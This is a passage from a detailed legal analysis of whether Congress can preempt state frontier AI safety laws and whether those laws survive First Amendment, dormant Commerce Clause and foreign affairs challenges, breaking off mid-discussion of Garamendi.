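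In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a federal prohibition. A 1992 law made it unlawful for a state to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" sports betting (U.S. Supreme Court, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, 2018). New Jersey legalized sports betting anyway, and the sports leagues sued. According to Justia's summary of *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court saw no difference between ordering a state to enact a law and forbidding it to enact one, because Congress is directing the state legislature either way.

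Preemption also stops state laws from working, so *Murphy* had to distinguish it from commandeering. The Court held that a preemption clause must exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. The Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law, but it does not satisfy either condition. Congress therefore preempts state law in the course of regulating private actors, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* puts it, rather than by commanding state governments.

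### Two ways to write a preemption clause

In June 2026, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described the draft Great American AI Act as barring states from "crafting or enforcing" laws aimed at model development for three years. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, the draft's own language would "preempt State regulation specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development". Law360's paraphrase is still a useful test because that kind of wording looks vulnerable under *Murphy*.

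The ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably survive because it would give developers a freedom they could assert in court. If California sued a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, the developer could cite the federal act as a defense. The sports-betting law, by contrast, stopped states from *permitting* an activity and gave private parties no federal right to engage in it.

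In *Murphy*, the Court approved wording much like this in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which provides that no state may "enact or enforce" a law related to airlines' rates, routes or services. Although the provision is worded as a restriction on states, the Court held that in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints.

A moratorium with no federal rules, like the one proposed in 2025, is harder to defend, because airlines remained subject to federal regulation after 1978. States could argue that such a law regulates no private party and only forbids state legislatures to act. The likely answer is that Congress may leave a market to competition and protect companies from state interference with that choice. Bullock notes that Congress made this decision about airlines, and a moratorium would be safer if it included a similar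 finding. The Great American AI Act needs such a finding less, because the June draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

The ban on "crafting" is different because it would sometimes bind only legislators, which *Murphy* forbids. Suppose the Illinois legislature wanted to pass a law in 2028 that would take effect only after the three-year ban ended. Developers would not have to do anything during the ban, so blocking the bill would protect no private freedom. A court would probably disregard or strike the word "crafting" and keep the ban on enforcement.

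Congress could avoid the problem by giving the right directly to developers. For example, it could allow a company to train, test and store a frontier model, subject to the federal act, without complying with any state requirement specific to model development. This provision would identify the private party, the protected conduct and the state rules it displaces. State legislatures could still pass conflicting laws, but states could not apply them to protected developers.

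Neither wording would clearly allow Congress to control a state's own use of AI. If California barred its police from using a certain model and Congress overrode that choice, Congress would be telling the state how to run its police force.

The clause's wording also affects which models it covers. The 2025 moratorium, as Bullock quotes it, protected AI models and systems "entered into interstate commerce". The Texas firm's internal model arguably never entered interstate commerce, so the moratorium might have left Texas free to regulate it, even though Congress could have covered it under *Raich*.

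Congress can also let states choose between regulating an activity under federal minimum standards and leaving the job to a federal agency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that gave states this choice for coal mining. A frontier AI law could similarly allow, but not require, states to run their own audit programs if the programs met a federal standard. Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants, subject to separate limits.

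### Congressional consent to state laws

Congress can strengthen state laws as well as displace them. The dormant Commerce Clause restrains states because the Constitution gives Congress authority over interstate commerce, so Congress can authorize state laws that the doctrine would otherwise bar.

The leading case is *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946). South Carolina taxed out-of-state insurers at three percent of the premiums they collected there and did not tax its own insurers in the same way. Ordinarily that would have been unlawful discrimination, but the Court upheld the tax because Congress had passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945, which declared that state regulation and taxation of insurance was in the public interest.

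Congress could use the same power to declare that states may require safety frameworks and audits from any developer whose model reaches their residents, wherever the developer trains it. That would defeat most claims that SB 53 or similar state laws burden interstate commerce too heavily.

Courts look for "unmistakably clear" consent from Congress before they exempt a state law from the dormant Commerce Clause. An ordinary savings clause is usually not enough. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), a federal statute provided that it did not deprive states of certain lawful authority over electricity exports. The Court held that this preserved whatever valid powers the states already had but gave them no new ones. A developer could therefore challenge a state AI law under the dormant Commerce Clause even if a federal AI act did not preempt it.

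A state law that burdens interstate commerce with Congress's consent must still satisfy the rest of the Constitution. In *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985), the Court held that promoting local business could not justify Alabama's tax preference for its own insurers under the Equal Protection Clause, even though the McCarran-Ferguson Act had removed the Commerce Clause objection. Congress also could not authorize a state to violate the First Amendment.

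### Leaving the scope to an agency

Members of Congress who cannot agree on which state laws to displace might leave the decision to an agency. A valid federal regulation preempts state law just as a statute does, if Congress gave the agency the necessary authority.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made the wording of that grant more important. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Since *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may draw on the agency's expertise. Where Congress has given an agency discretion, courts must respect that choice, but they also enforce the grant's limits and check that the agency reasoned properly.

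Suppose Congress preempted state laws that "unduly burden" frontier development and told the Commerce Department to administer the act. If the department concluded that Illinois's audits were an undue burden, a court would decide for itself what the phrase means. If the act instead told the department to determine by regulation, after weighing listed factors, which state requirements unduly burden development, Congress would have given that judgment to the department. To overturn the department's decision, Illinois would have to show that the department had ignored a factor, lacked evidence or exceeded its authority.

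Even before *Loper Bright*, judges were wary of agencies' opinions about preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of a drug label blocked injury suits. Agencies understand how a state rule affects their programs, but they have no special expertise in federalism. Under the major questions doctrine of *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a court might also require especially clear authority from Congress for an agency decision of great economic and political importance.

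An agency cannot preempt state law in an area that it has no power to regulate. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules, which bar broadband providers from favoring some internet traffic. The Commission had given up its main source of authority over those providers.

Jung's claim about the Future of AI Innovation Act faces the same difficulty. The bill would direct CAISI to help other agencies develop voluntary best practices, and Jung argues that those agencies could then occupy the whole field of AI regulation and impliedly preempt state law. But voluntary practices impose no duties on developers, so it is hard to see how they could occupy the field. The agencies would need binding rules, and authority from Congress to make them.

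Delegation would also make preemption less stable. A new administration could restore state laws or displace more of them through new rulemaking, and each change would invite a lawsuit. But an agency could respond to new capabilities faster than Congress does.

### Disclosure duties and the First Amendment

The First Amendment applies to Congress directly and to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, so a federal law that copied SB 53 would face much the same free-speech objections. These objections matter a great deal because the state frontier laws work mainly by requiring developers to publish information.

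*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use for compelled disclosure. Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone must say, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few laws survive it. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, requires the government to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The third and most lenient test allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome.

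The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require that such ads mention those costs. For years afterward, courts usually applied this test to laws requiring businesses to disclose facts.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that less predictable. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that a scientific dispute also makes a required statement controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and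 the weedkiller glyphosate on that ground.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how their terms of service defined and addressed categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). The court treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that the state could make a company disclose its existing moderation policies, but not its position on politically charged categories the state had chosen.

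The first major test for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the data and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. In extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI products and so are probably commercial speech. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had presented more evidence.

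The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal over California's training-data disclosure law on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and argues that rivals would learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. California describes the required summaries as ordinary product facts. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

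Nine days before that hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a decision that may matter more for SB 53. The judges allowed the state to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, finding that these were factual disclosures relevant to investors and probably passed intermediate scrutiny. They blocked the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, as well as a separate law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk. They held that the risk reports required "subjective ideological assessments" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future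 legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations. The ruling was preliminary, and one judge dissented in part.

Parts of SB 53 resemble the emissions reports. A model's release date, intended uses and restrictions are facts about the developer's own product. The safety framework is also relatively safe from legal challenge to the extent that it describes what the company actually does, though SB 53 requires it to address subjects chosen by the state. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the most vulnerable to challenge because they require a judgment about whether a model might contribute to mass death, and experts disagree about that.

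California would have good replies. A developer can test its own model and report the results, whereas companies had to forecast in their climate reports how legislators and courts would behave. Preventing mass casualties is also about as compelling an interest as a state can have. California would have more trouble showing that its law is narrowly tailored. The *Sanchez* judges thought California could have regulated emissions directly instead of compelling speech about climate risk. A developer could similarly argue that the state should require safety measures, or collect the risk summaries confidentially, instead of making companies publish them. A legislature that chose disclosure because it was less burdensome could therefore face a stricter constitutional test than one that regulated the models themselves.

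In its case against AB 2013, xAI claims that the forced release of trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. SB 53 would be less vulnerable to this claim because it allows companies to redact trade secrets, a protection AB 2013 lacks. The Institute for Law & AI calls this exemption a "safety valve" that reduces the risk.

A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would bind federal trial courts in California, but not those in New York or Illinois. If the Supreme Court took the case and adopted a strict test, its ruling would limit all three states and any federal disclosure law Congress passed to replace theirs.

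## May a state regulate AI developers outside its borders?

A state can regulate products sold to its residents, even if the sellers then have to change how they work elsewhere. It cannot regulate a transaction that takes place wholly in another state between people with no connection to the regulating state. Frontier AI statutes fit neither rule neatly, because they apply to models that residents use but also impose duties on training, security and internal testing, which a developer may carry out elsewhere.

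The main constitutional limit is the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts use it to strike down state laws that discriminate against other states' businesses. They sometimes also strike down laws that directly control commerce outside the state, under the extraterritoriality doctrine. Under Pike balancing, they can strike down even a nondiscriminatory law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

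### Discrimination

Courts are strictest with laws that protect local businesses from competition. In *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935), New York had set a minimum price for milk and barred the resale of milk bought more cheaply in Vermont, where farmers had lower costs. The Supreme Court struck down the law and later compared it to a tariff.

A law can discriminate without mentioning other states. *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the source of Pike balancing, concerned an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The order would have forced one company to build a $200,000 packing plant in Arizona, although the work could be done more efficiently elsewhere.

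The frontier statutes do not favor local developers over out-of-state ones. SB 53 falls most heavily on California's own companies. The New York and Illinois laws mostly burden companies based elsewhere, but that alone is not discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a ban on gas stations run by oil producers, even though Maryland had no oil producers and the entire burden fell on out-of-state companies. The law did not shield local gas stations from other out-of-state competitors. The law firm Ropes & Gray likewise notes that most state AI laws do not expressly favor local developers. The Illinois law would be more vulnerable to challenge if it accepted only auditors with offices in Illinois, and the California law would be more vulnerable if it exempted models trained on computers in California.

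### Extraterritoriality from *Edgar* to *Ross*

The extraterritoriality doctrine is harder to define because the Supreme Court has described it differently over time. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court considered an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. MITE, a Delaware corporation based in Connecticut, had offered to buy shares of Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois company. The law required bidders to give 20 days' notice and register their offers with the state. Illinois's secretary of state could hold a hearing with no fixed deadline and block an offer as unfair. The law could apply even if none of the target's shareholders lived in Illinois, as long as the company had other ties to the state.

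Four justices concluded that Illinois was directly regulating transactions wholly outside its borders. They feared that similar laws in other states would stifle takeovers altogether. Only the *Pike* analysis won a majority, with five justices agreeing that the burden on a national market in shares was excessive. *Edgar* is therefore a weaker precedent on extraterritoriality than on *Pike* balancing.

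A majority adopted the broader idea in *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989). Beer cost more in Connecticut than in neighboring states, and residents near the border drove across to buy it. Connecticut responded by requiring out-of-state brewers and importers to affirm, when they posted their Connecticut prices, that those prices were no higher than the ones they charged in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. A brewer planning a discount in New York therefore had to consider what the discount would cost it in Connecticut. The Court held that the law had the "practical effect" of controlling commerce outside the state. It also found the law discriminatory because it did not apply to brewers that sold only in Connecticut.

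Businesses later cited the "practical effect" language against many other state laws. Pork producers relied on it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the leading modern case. California's voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so farms elsewhere would bear most of the initial cost. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law treated California's farmers the same way, but argued that a state may almost never control commerce outside its borders, even if it doesn't discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

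All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read *Healy* and the earlier price cases as decisions about protectionism. He pointed out that many, perhaps most, state laws affect behavior elsewhere. State income taxes lead people to move, for example, and environmental laws influence where companies build factories. A rule against such effects would threaten laws that states have always been allowed to pass.

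The Court still left territorial limits in place. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar* as a case about a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Proposition 12 applied only to pork that companies chose to sell in California. He also cited an old criminal-law rule that a state may not prosecute another state's citizen for an act elsewhere unless the person intended the act to cause harm inside the state and it did.

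The Court did not decide which part of the Constitution sets such limits. The Volokh Conspiracy concluded that "the dormant Commerce Clause will no longer serve as a Territoriality Clause", but that some other part of the Constitution must set them. Gorsuch mentioned the Due Process Clause and the Constitution's structure, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested several other clauses in a separate opinion. The source matters if Congress wants to support state AI laws, because its consent can save a law from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge but not from a due process challenge.

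### How the justices split on Pike balancing

The pork producers also argued that Proposition 12 failed Pike balancing. They lost five to four, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about whether a court could weigh this law's burdens against its benefits and whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Could a court weigh the burdens and benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Result |
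|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the claim |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the claim |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the claim |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the lower court reconsider it |

Six justices thus thought that a court could do the weighing, and five thought that the alleged burden was substantial, but the producers lost because only four held both views. Courts can still apply Pike balancing, but a challenger must first show more than higher costs for companies that prefer their existing methods.

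Justice Amy Coney Barrett could provide the fifth vote for full balancing in an AI case. She thought that judges could not weigh Californians' moral objection to animal cruelty against money, but frontier statutes aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which governments routinely compare with the cost of regulation. She might therefore be willing to weigh the benefits of SB 53. Full balancing would not necessarily help developers, since preventing mass death is a weighty state interest.

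Chief Justice John Roberts emphasized the allegation that Proposition 12 would force changes even on farmers who did not want to sell in California, which he distinguished from an ordinary effect across state lines. A national chatbot company would have trouble making the same complaint because it has chosen to serve Californians. But SB 53 as written also covers a Boston developer with no California customers, which could easily make that complaint.

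Developers might also compare AI services to transportation, where the Court has been more willing to strike down even-handed state laws. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), it struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to use a particular kind of mudguard. Changing mudguards on entering the state could take two to four hours and be dangerous. AI developers would face an equivalent problem if one state required a safeguard in a model's weights that another state prohibited. The present frontier statutes do not conflict in that way. For example, a developer that reports an incident in time for New York and Illinois also meets California's longer ordinary deadline.

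### Rulings since *Ross*

Lower courts agree that *Ross* narrowed the extraterritoriality doctrine but disagree about how much of it remains. The most important decision against a state is *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit. Minnesota had prohibited manufacturers from excessively raising the price of generic drugs that were eventually sold to consumers in the state. Manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers and do not control where the drugs end up. None of the manufacturers in the suit was a Minnesota company, nor were the three largest wholesalers.

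Minnesota conceded that, under its drug price law, it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit concluded that this would control the price of a transaction wholly outside the state, as in *Edgar*, and that the law was probably invalid even though it did not discriminate. In August 2025, the court declined to rehear the case (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025).

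A developer in Texas could argue that the frontier statutes similarly regulate what it does there because its model later reaches New York. The analogy is imperfect because the Eighth Circuit's reasoning concerned prices, which the frontier statutes do not control. The drug manufacturers also sold to wholesalers, whereas a company that runs a chatbot deals directly with its users and can decide whether to serve New Yorkers. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download is closer to the manufacturers, because it cannot control where copies go.

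A federal trial court in Illinois reached the opposite result in September 2025 on a similar drug-pricing law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*, the court refused to block the law because the manufacturers were unlikely to show that it violated the extraterritoriality principle. The manufacturers appealed to the Seventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026), arguing that Illinois was restricting a sale between two out-of-state parties merely because someone might resell the drugs in Illinois. The Illinois Attorney General filed the state's response, *Brief of Defendant-Appellee* (2026), in July. A Seventh Circuit ruling would bind federal trial courts in Illinois, so it could affect a challenge to the audit requirement in SB 315. The *Ellison* decision does not bind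 courts in any of the three states with frontier laws.

The doctrine can also apply to laws unrelated to prices. A Rhode Island truck dealer protested when the manufacturer Daimler planned a new dealership in another state but within the dealer's market area. Rhode Island's highest court read the state's dealer law as covering such a dealership. The First Circuit held that the state could not extend the law that far, according to *First Circuit Rejects Rhode Island's Cross-Border Dealer Reach*, a note by the law firm Barack Ferrazzano. Daimler's business with a Rhode Island dealer did not let the state regulate Daimler's dealerships elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a state might not be able to regulate all of a developer's work just because the developer has customers there.

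*State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), by the industry group American Innovators Network, identifies the unsettled cases as those in which a state directly regulates conduct wherever it occurs, without distinguishing between local and outside activity. Much of SB 53 regulates conduct in this way.

Little recent authority addresses online services. In July 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let the technology trade group NetChoice add a dormant Commerce Clause claim to its challenge to the state's children's online safety law. MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) reported that the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. NetChoice claims that the law might require websites to collect data on where users live or to apply Maryland's rules outside the state.

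No court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier AI statute is valid. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 has, but many of the companies it covers are based in the state and have little ground to object that it regulates outsiders.

### Can developers tailor AI to each state?

The Maryland dispute revives an argument from the early internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial court struck down a New York law on sexual material online. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the decision rested on the factual premise that publishers could not distinguish New Yorkers from other visitors. If so, a California website would have had to follow New York's rules for every visitor, and even a law aimed at protecting New Yorkers would have regulated speech and commerce across the country.

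The essay argues that this premise is out of date. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The Court recognized that the internet had changed greatly since its early internet cases. The essay adds that companies can now use location data, identity checks and access controls to follow different rules in different states, so a burden that once seemed excessive may now be incidental.

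*Paxton* gives that argument only indirect support, because it is a First Amendment case and does not apply the dormant Commerce Clause. The Texas law also required sites to determine a visitor's age, not the visitor's state. A court could cite the decision for the general point that old assumptions about the internet need checking, but a state would still have to show that AI developers can separate the regulated activity by state.

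AI developers can use billing addresses and network locations to estimate which state a customer is in, then block their chatbot there, add a warning or turn on a stricter filter. Some users will disguise their location, but a state could require reasonable efforts instead of perfect exclusion. Ropes & Gray suggests that AI models may be easier to restrict by location than other online content, which would help states argue that they regulate only what companies offer locally.

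Training is harder to divide by state. A training run happens before the developer has any users to sort by state, and it produces one set of weights that can serve the whole country, so the developer cannot apply New York's rules only to the part that will benefit New Yorkers. It could train a separate model for New York, but a second frontier-scale run would be extremely expensive. Fine-tuning a New York version would cost less, but that version would still depend on the original run, and a thief in Texas could still steal the original weights.

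A safety framework is also hard to tailor to one state. A developer could publish separate documents for New York and California, but both would have to describe decisions it makes only once, such as how it tests for dangerous capabilities or who can copy the weights. If New York penalized the developer for failing to follow its own framework, the developer would have to change a practice that affected users everywhere. Developers that release weights publicly also cannot recall the copies or restrict them by state.

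The reply based on *Paxton* is therefore strong for rules about what a chatbot may do with a state's residents, but much weaker for the main duties in the frontier statutes. This weakness does not make the statutes invalid. The pork producers also alleged that their product was hard to divide. One pig yields cuts for many buyers, and processors said they would need expensive new systems to keep compliant meat separate. The Supreme Court still rejected the producers' extraterritoriality claim. In the part of his opinion on the size of the burden, Gorsuch noted that producers could comply for all their pigs, separate their operations or leave the California market.

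Critics of state regulation say that AI developers have fewer choices than pork producers. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, makes this argument. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and would gain from weaker state regulation, similarly argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state proposals leave developers few options and impose costs outside the state that substantially outweigh their local benefits. The contrast with pork is a reasonable argument about the size of the burden under Pike, but it cannot restore the broad extraterritoriality rule that all nine justices rejected.

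The effect of indivisibility also depends on what the law requires. It can make a disclosure law cheaper to follow, because one published framework can satisfy several states. It would make conflicting technical rules much more expensive to follow, because a developer cannot easily build one set of weights that meets incompatible requirements.

### A framework, an audit and a ban on training

For the example developer, which is based in California but trains its models in Texas, California's framework requirement is the easiest case. The requirement does not discriminate, and California has unquestioned authority over the company. The framework must describe work in Texas, but states often require local companies to report on their operations elsewhere. The burden under Pike would probably be modest, since the developer mainly has to write down and follow its own safety procedures.

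New York's claim is somewhat weaker because its only connection is that the model is available to New Yorkers. Like Proposition 12, its law applies to a product that an outside company has chosen to offer in the state and can withdraw if it does not want to comply. But Proposition 12 banned certain sales, whereas New York directly orders the developer to publish and follow a framework covering its work in other states. A court would probably treat that duty as a reasonable consequence of doing business in New York, especially since the developer chooses its own safeguards.

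The Illinois audit reaches further into the developer's operations. An auditor may have to interview staff in California and inspect security controls in Texas, and the developer must pay for this work even if it has changed nothing in its Illinois service. The law still treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, because the auditor need not be from Illinois and a local developer would have the same duty. The audit also checks whether the developer meets its existing duties and does not impose Illinois's own rules for training.

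The developer's best argument against the audit would be that Illinois did not clearly limit the requirement to models available in the state. If the developer withdrew from Illinois and still had to hire an auditor, the state would be regulating conduct elsewhere without the local sales that mattered in *Ross*. A court could avoid that problem by interpreting the law to cover only developers with some activity in Illinois. A developer that keeps its Illinois customers would probably need to win under *Pike* by proving that the audit costs far more than the added safety is worth.

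No state bans frontier training, but suppose Illinois prohibited anyone from training a model with more than 10^27 operations. If a developer with customers in Illinois trained its models in Texas, the ban would stop it from doing something there that Texas permits. In a brief filed in *Ross*, the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer (2022) distinguished conditions on goods entering a state from direct regulation of business in another state. A training ban would be direct regulation. The developer's Illinois customers would connect the state to the company but not to the training run, so the ban would very likely be invalid as applied to this developer.

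Illinois could instead ban the sale in Illinois of any model trained above the limit. This would closely resemble Proposition 12 and would probably survive an extraterritoriality challenge, but it would give Illinois residents much less protection from catastrophic risk. A terrorist in another state could still use the model, and the developer could still lose control of it in Texas. Proposition 12 served its moral purpose by keeping the offending pork out of California's shops, but a sales ban in Illinois would not stop a pandemic that began elsewhere from reaching the state. A court applying Pike might therefore find a large burden on commerce and only a small local benefit.

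California could make a stronger claim to ban the same training run, because the developer's executives and engineers work there. If they start and control the run from California, the regulated conduct takes place partly in that state. The more serious challenge would come under *Pike*, because the ban would deprive customers in the other 49 states of the model. In *Edgar*, the Court did not count protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere as a benefit of Illinois's law, and California might likewise have to justify its ban by the benefit to Californians alone. Preventing a credible risk of mass death could still justify the ban, but the state would need evidence that the training run created such a risk and that a less restrictive measure would not reduce it.

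California's November proposal for emergency shutdowns raises the same issue. An order to stop serving a dangerous model to Californians would be easier to defend than an order to switch it off for Texans, particularly if the developer had its headquarters and computers outside California.

### The best arguments for each side

The strongest plaintiff to challenge a frontier statute would be a company with no connection to the state, such as the Texas firm that trains a model for use only in its Texas offices. If the firm's revenue were high enough, California could in theory demand summaries of its internal-use assessments. The firm has sold nothing in California, so it cannot avoid the law by leaving the market. *Ross* preserved *Edgar* for situations much like this one, and both *Edgar* and *Healy* warned about what would happen if many states passed the same kind of law. If California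 could regulate the firm merely because its model might someday harm Californians, every other state could regulate it on the same grounds.

That argument is strong, but a win could be narrow. California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it, so a judge might interpret SB 53 not to cover the firm. A judge who found the law unconstitutional could also block its enforcement only against companies like this one. In the Minnesota drug case, the courts protected certain out-of-state manufacturers, as the O'Neill Institute notes in *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing*. Either way, developers based in California would still have to comply.

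A developer with customers nationwide would need a broader argument. It could argue that it cannot divide its weights or training process by state, that it cannot realistically abandon markets as large as California and New York, and that each new state law adds costs without adding much safety. This argument would be stronger if states adopted incompatible rules, or if a state refused to accept an equivalent audit performed for another state. It is weaker under today's laws because the frameworks and transparency reports they require largely overlap.

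California, New York and Illinois could reply that they treat all developers alike and mainly require them to explain and follow their own safety procedures. Their interest is also stronger than the one behind the pork law that survived in *Ross*. If California may exclude pork because its residents object to how farmers elsewhere treat pigs, it should be able to ask a company how it prevents its product from being used to kill them. A biological attack or cyberattack planned elsewhere could reach the state quickly.

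The states could also cite Gorsuch's point in *Ross* that pork producers who wanted a uniform national rule could ask Congress for one, though Congress had repeatedly declined. AI companies are in a similar position after the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium. Some critics have therefore looked for other constitutional grounds. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a test, not binding on any court, that asks whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. It does so partly because *Ross* weakened the dormant Commerce Clause.

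Under current law, states have the better case for requiring frameworks, incident reports and audits from developers that serve their residents. Developers have the better case against duties on companies with no connection to the state, and against a state's attempt to stop training elsewhere. The hardest disputes would involve a company that serves a state's residents but keeps its most dangerous model for internal use in another state. *Ross* does not settle whether the regulating state's authority depends on its connection to the company, which exists here, or to the model, which does not.

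## Does national security law already exclude the states?

A developer that lost its commerce arguments could still claim that frontier models are a defense matter, and that only the federal government may regulate defense and foreign relations. Existing law gives that claim little support. Courts have displaced state laws in this area because of a federal statute, an agreement with a foreign government, or a state's open judgment of foreign regimes. The state frontier statutes do not conflict with federal authority in any of these ways on their face, although particular applications could. The federal government restricted several models in 2026, but mostly by request or on terms it has not published.

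### State laws that affect foreign relations

Foreign affairs preemption displaces state laws that intrude on the federal government's conduct of foreign relations. Most of the leading decisions rest on narrower grounds than their sweeping statements about federal supremacy suggest.

*Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941) concerned a Pennsylvania law that required adult foreigners to register every year, pay a fee and carry an identity card. Congress then passed its own law, which required a single registration and no card. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the federal law overrode Pennsylvania's because no state could "add to or take from the force and effect" of a federal statute on the subject. Black did not decide whether states could have registered foreigners if Congress had passed no law, which is roughly the situation with frontier AI today.

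*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) also depended on a federal statute. Massachusetts had restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later, Congress authorized narrower sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the state law even though companies could have obeyed both laws, as Justice Samuel Alito recalled in his dissent in *Hencely*, the 2026 case about the Bagram bombing. The rigid state boycott had weakened the president's bargaining position.

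Congress gave the Commerce Department comparable discretion over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If California barred developers from serving customers in a named country, the federal government would have a strong argument under *Crosby*. A duty to publish a safety framework does not affect who may buy a model abroad.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) is the main case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law without a conflicting federal statute or agreement. An Oregon resident had died, leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon law let foreigners inherit only if they proved that their government gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the inheritance. State judges had used such laws to pass judgment on communist governments. The Court held that Oregon had intruded on foreign affairs, although the Justice Department had told it that the law did not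 unduly interfere with diplomacy. The Court distinguished an earlier case about a California inheritance law, which it said had seemed to have only "some incidental or indirect effect in foreign countries".

The Supreme Court has not struck down another state law on this ground alone. The Ninth Circuit did in 2012, when it rejected a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. It asked whether the state was really addressing a traditional state responsibility. SB 53 should pass that test, because preventing deaths is such a responsibility and the law treats foreign and American developers alike. A state ban on Chinese models, justified by the conduct of China's government, would be far more vulnerable.

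### Agreements made by the president

Developers' closest precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. The law required insurers to disclose details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could find unpaid claims. An insurer that refused could lose its state license, according to PropertyCasualty360's *High Court Strikes Down Calif. Holocaust Law* (2003).

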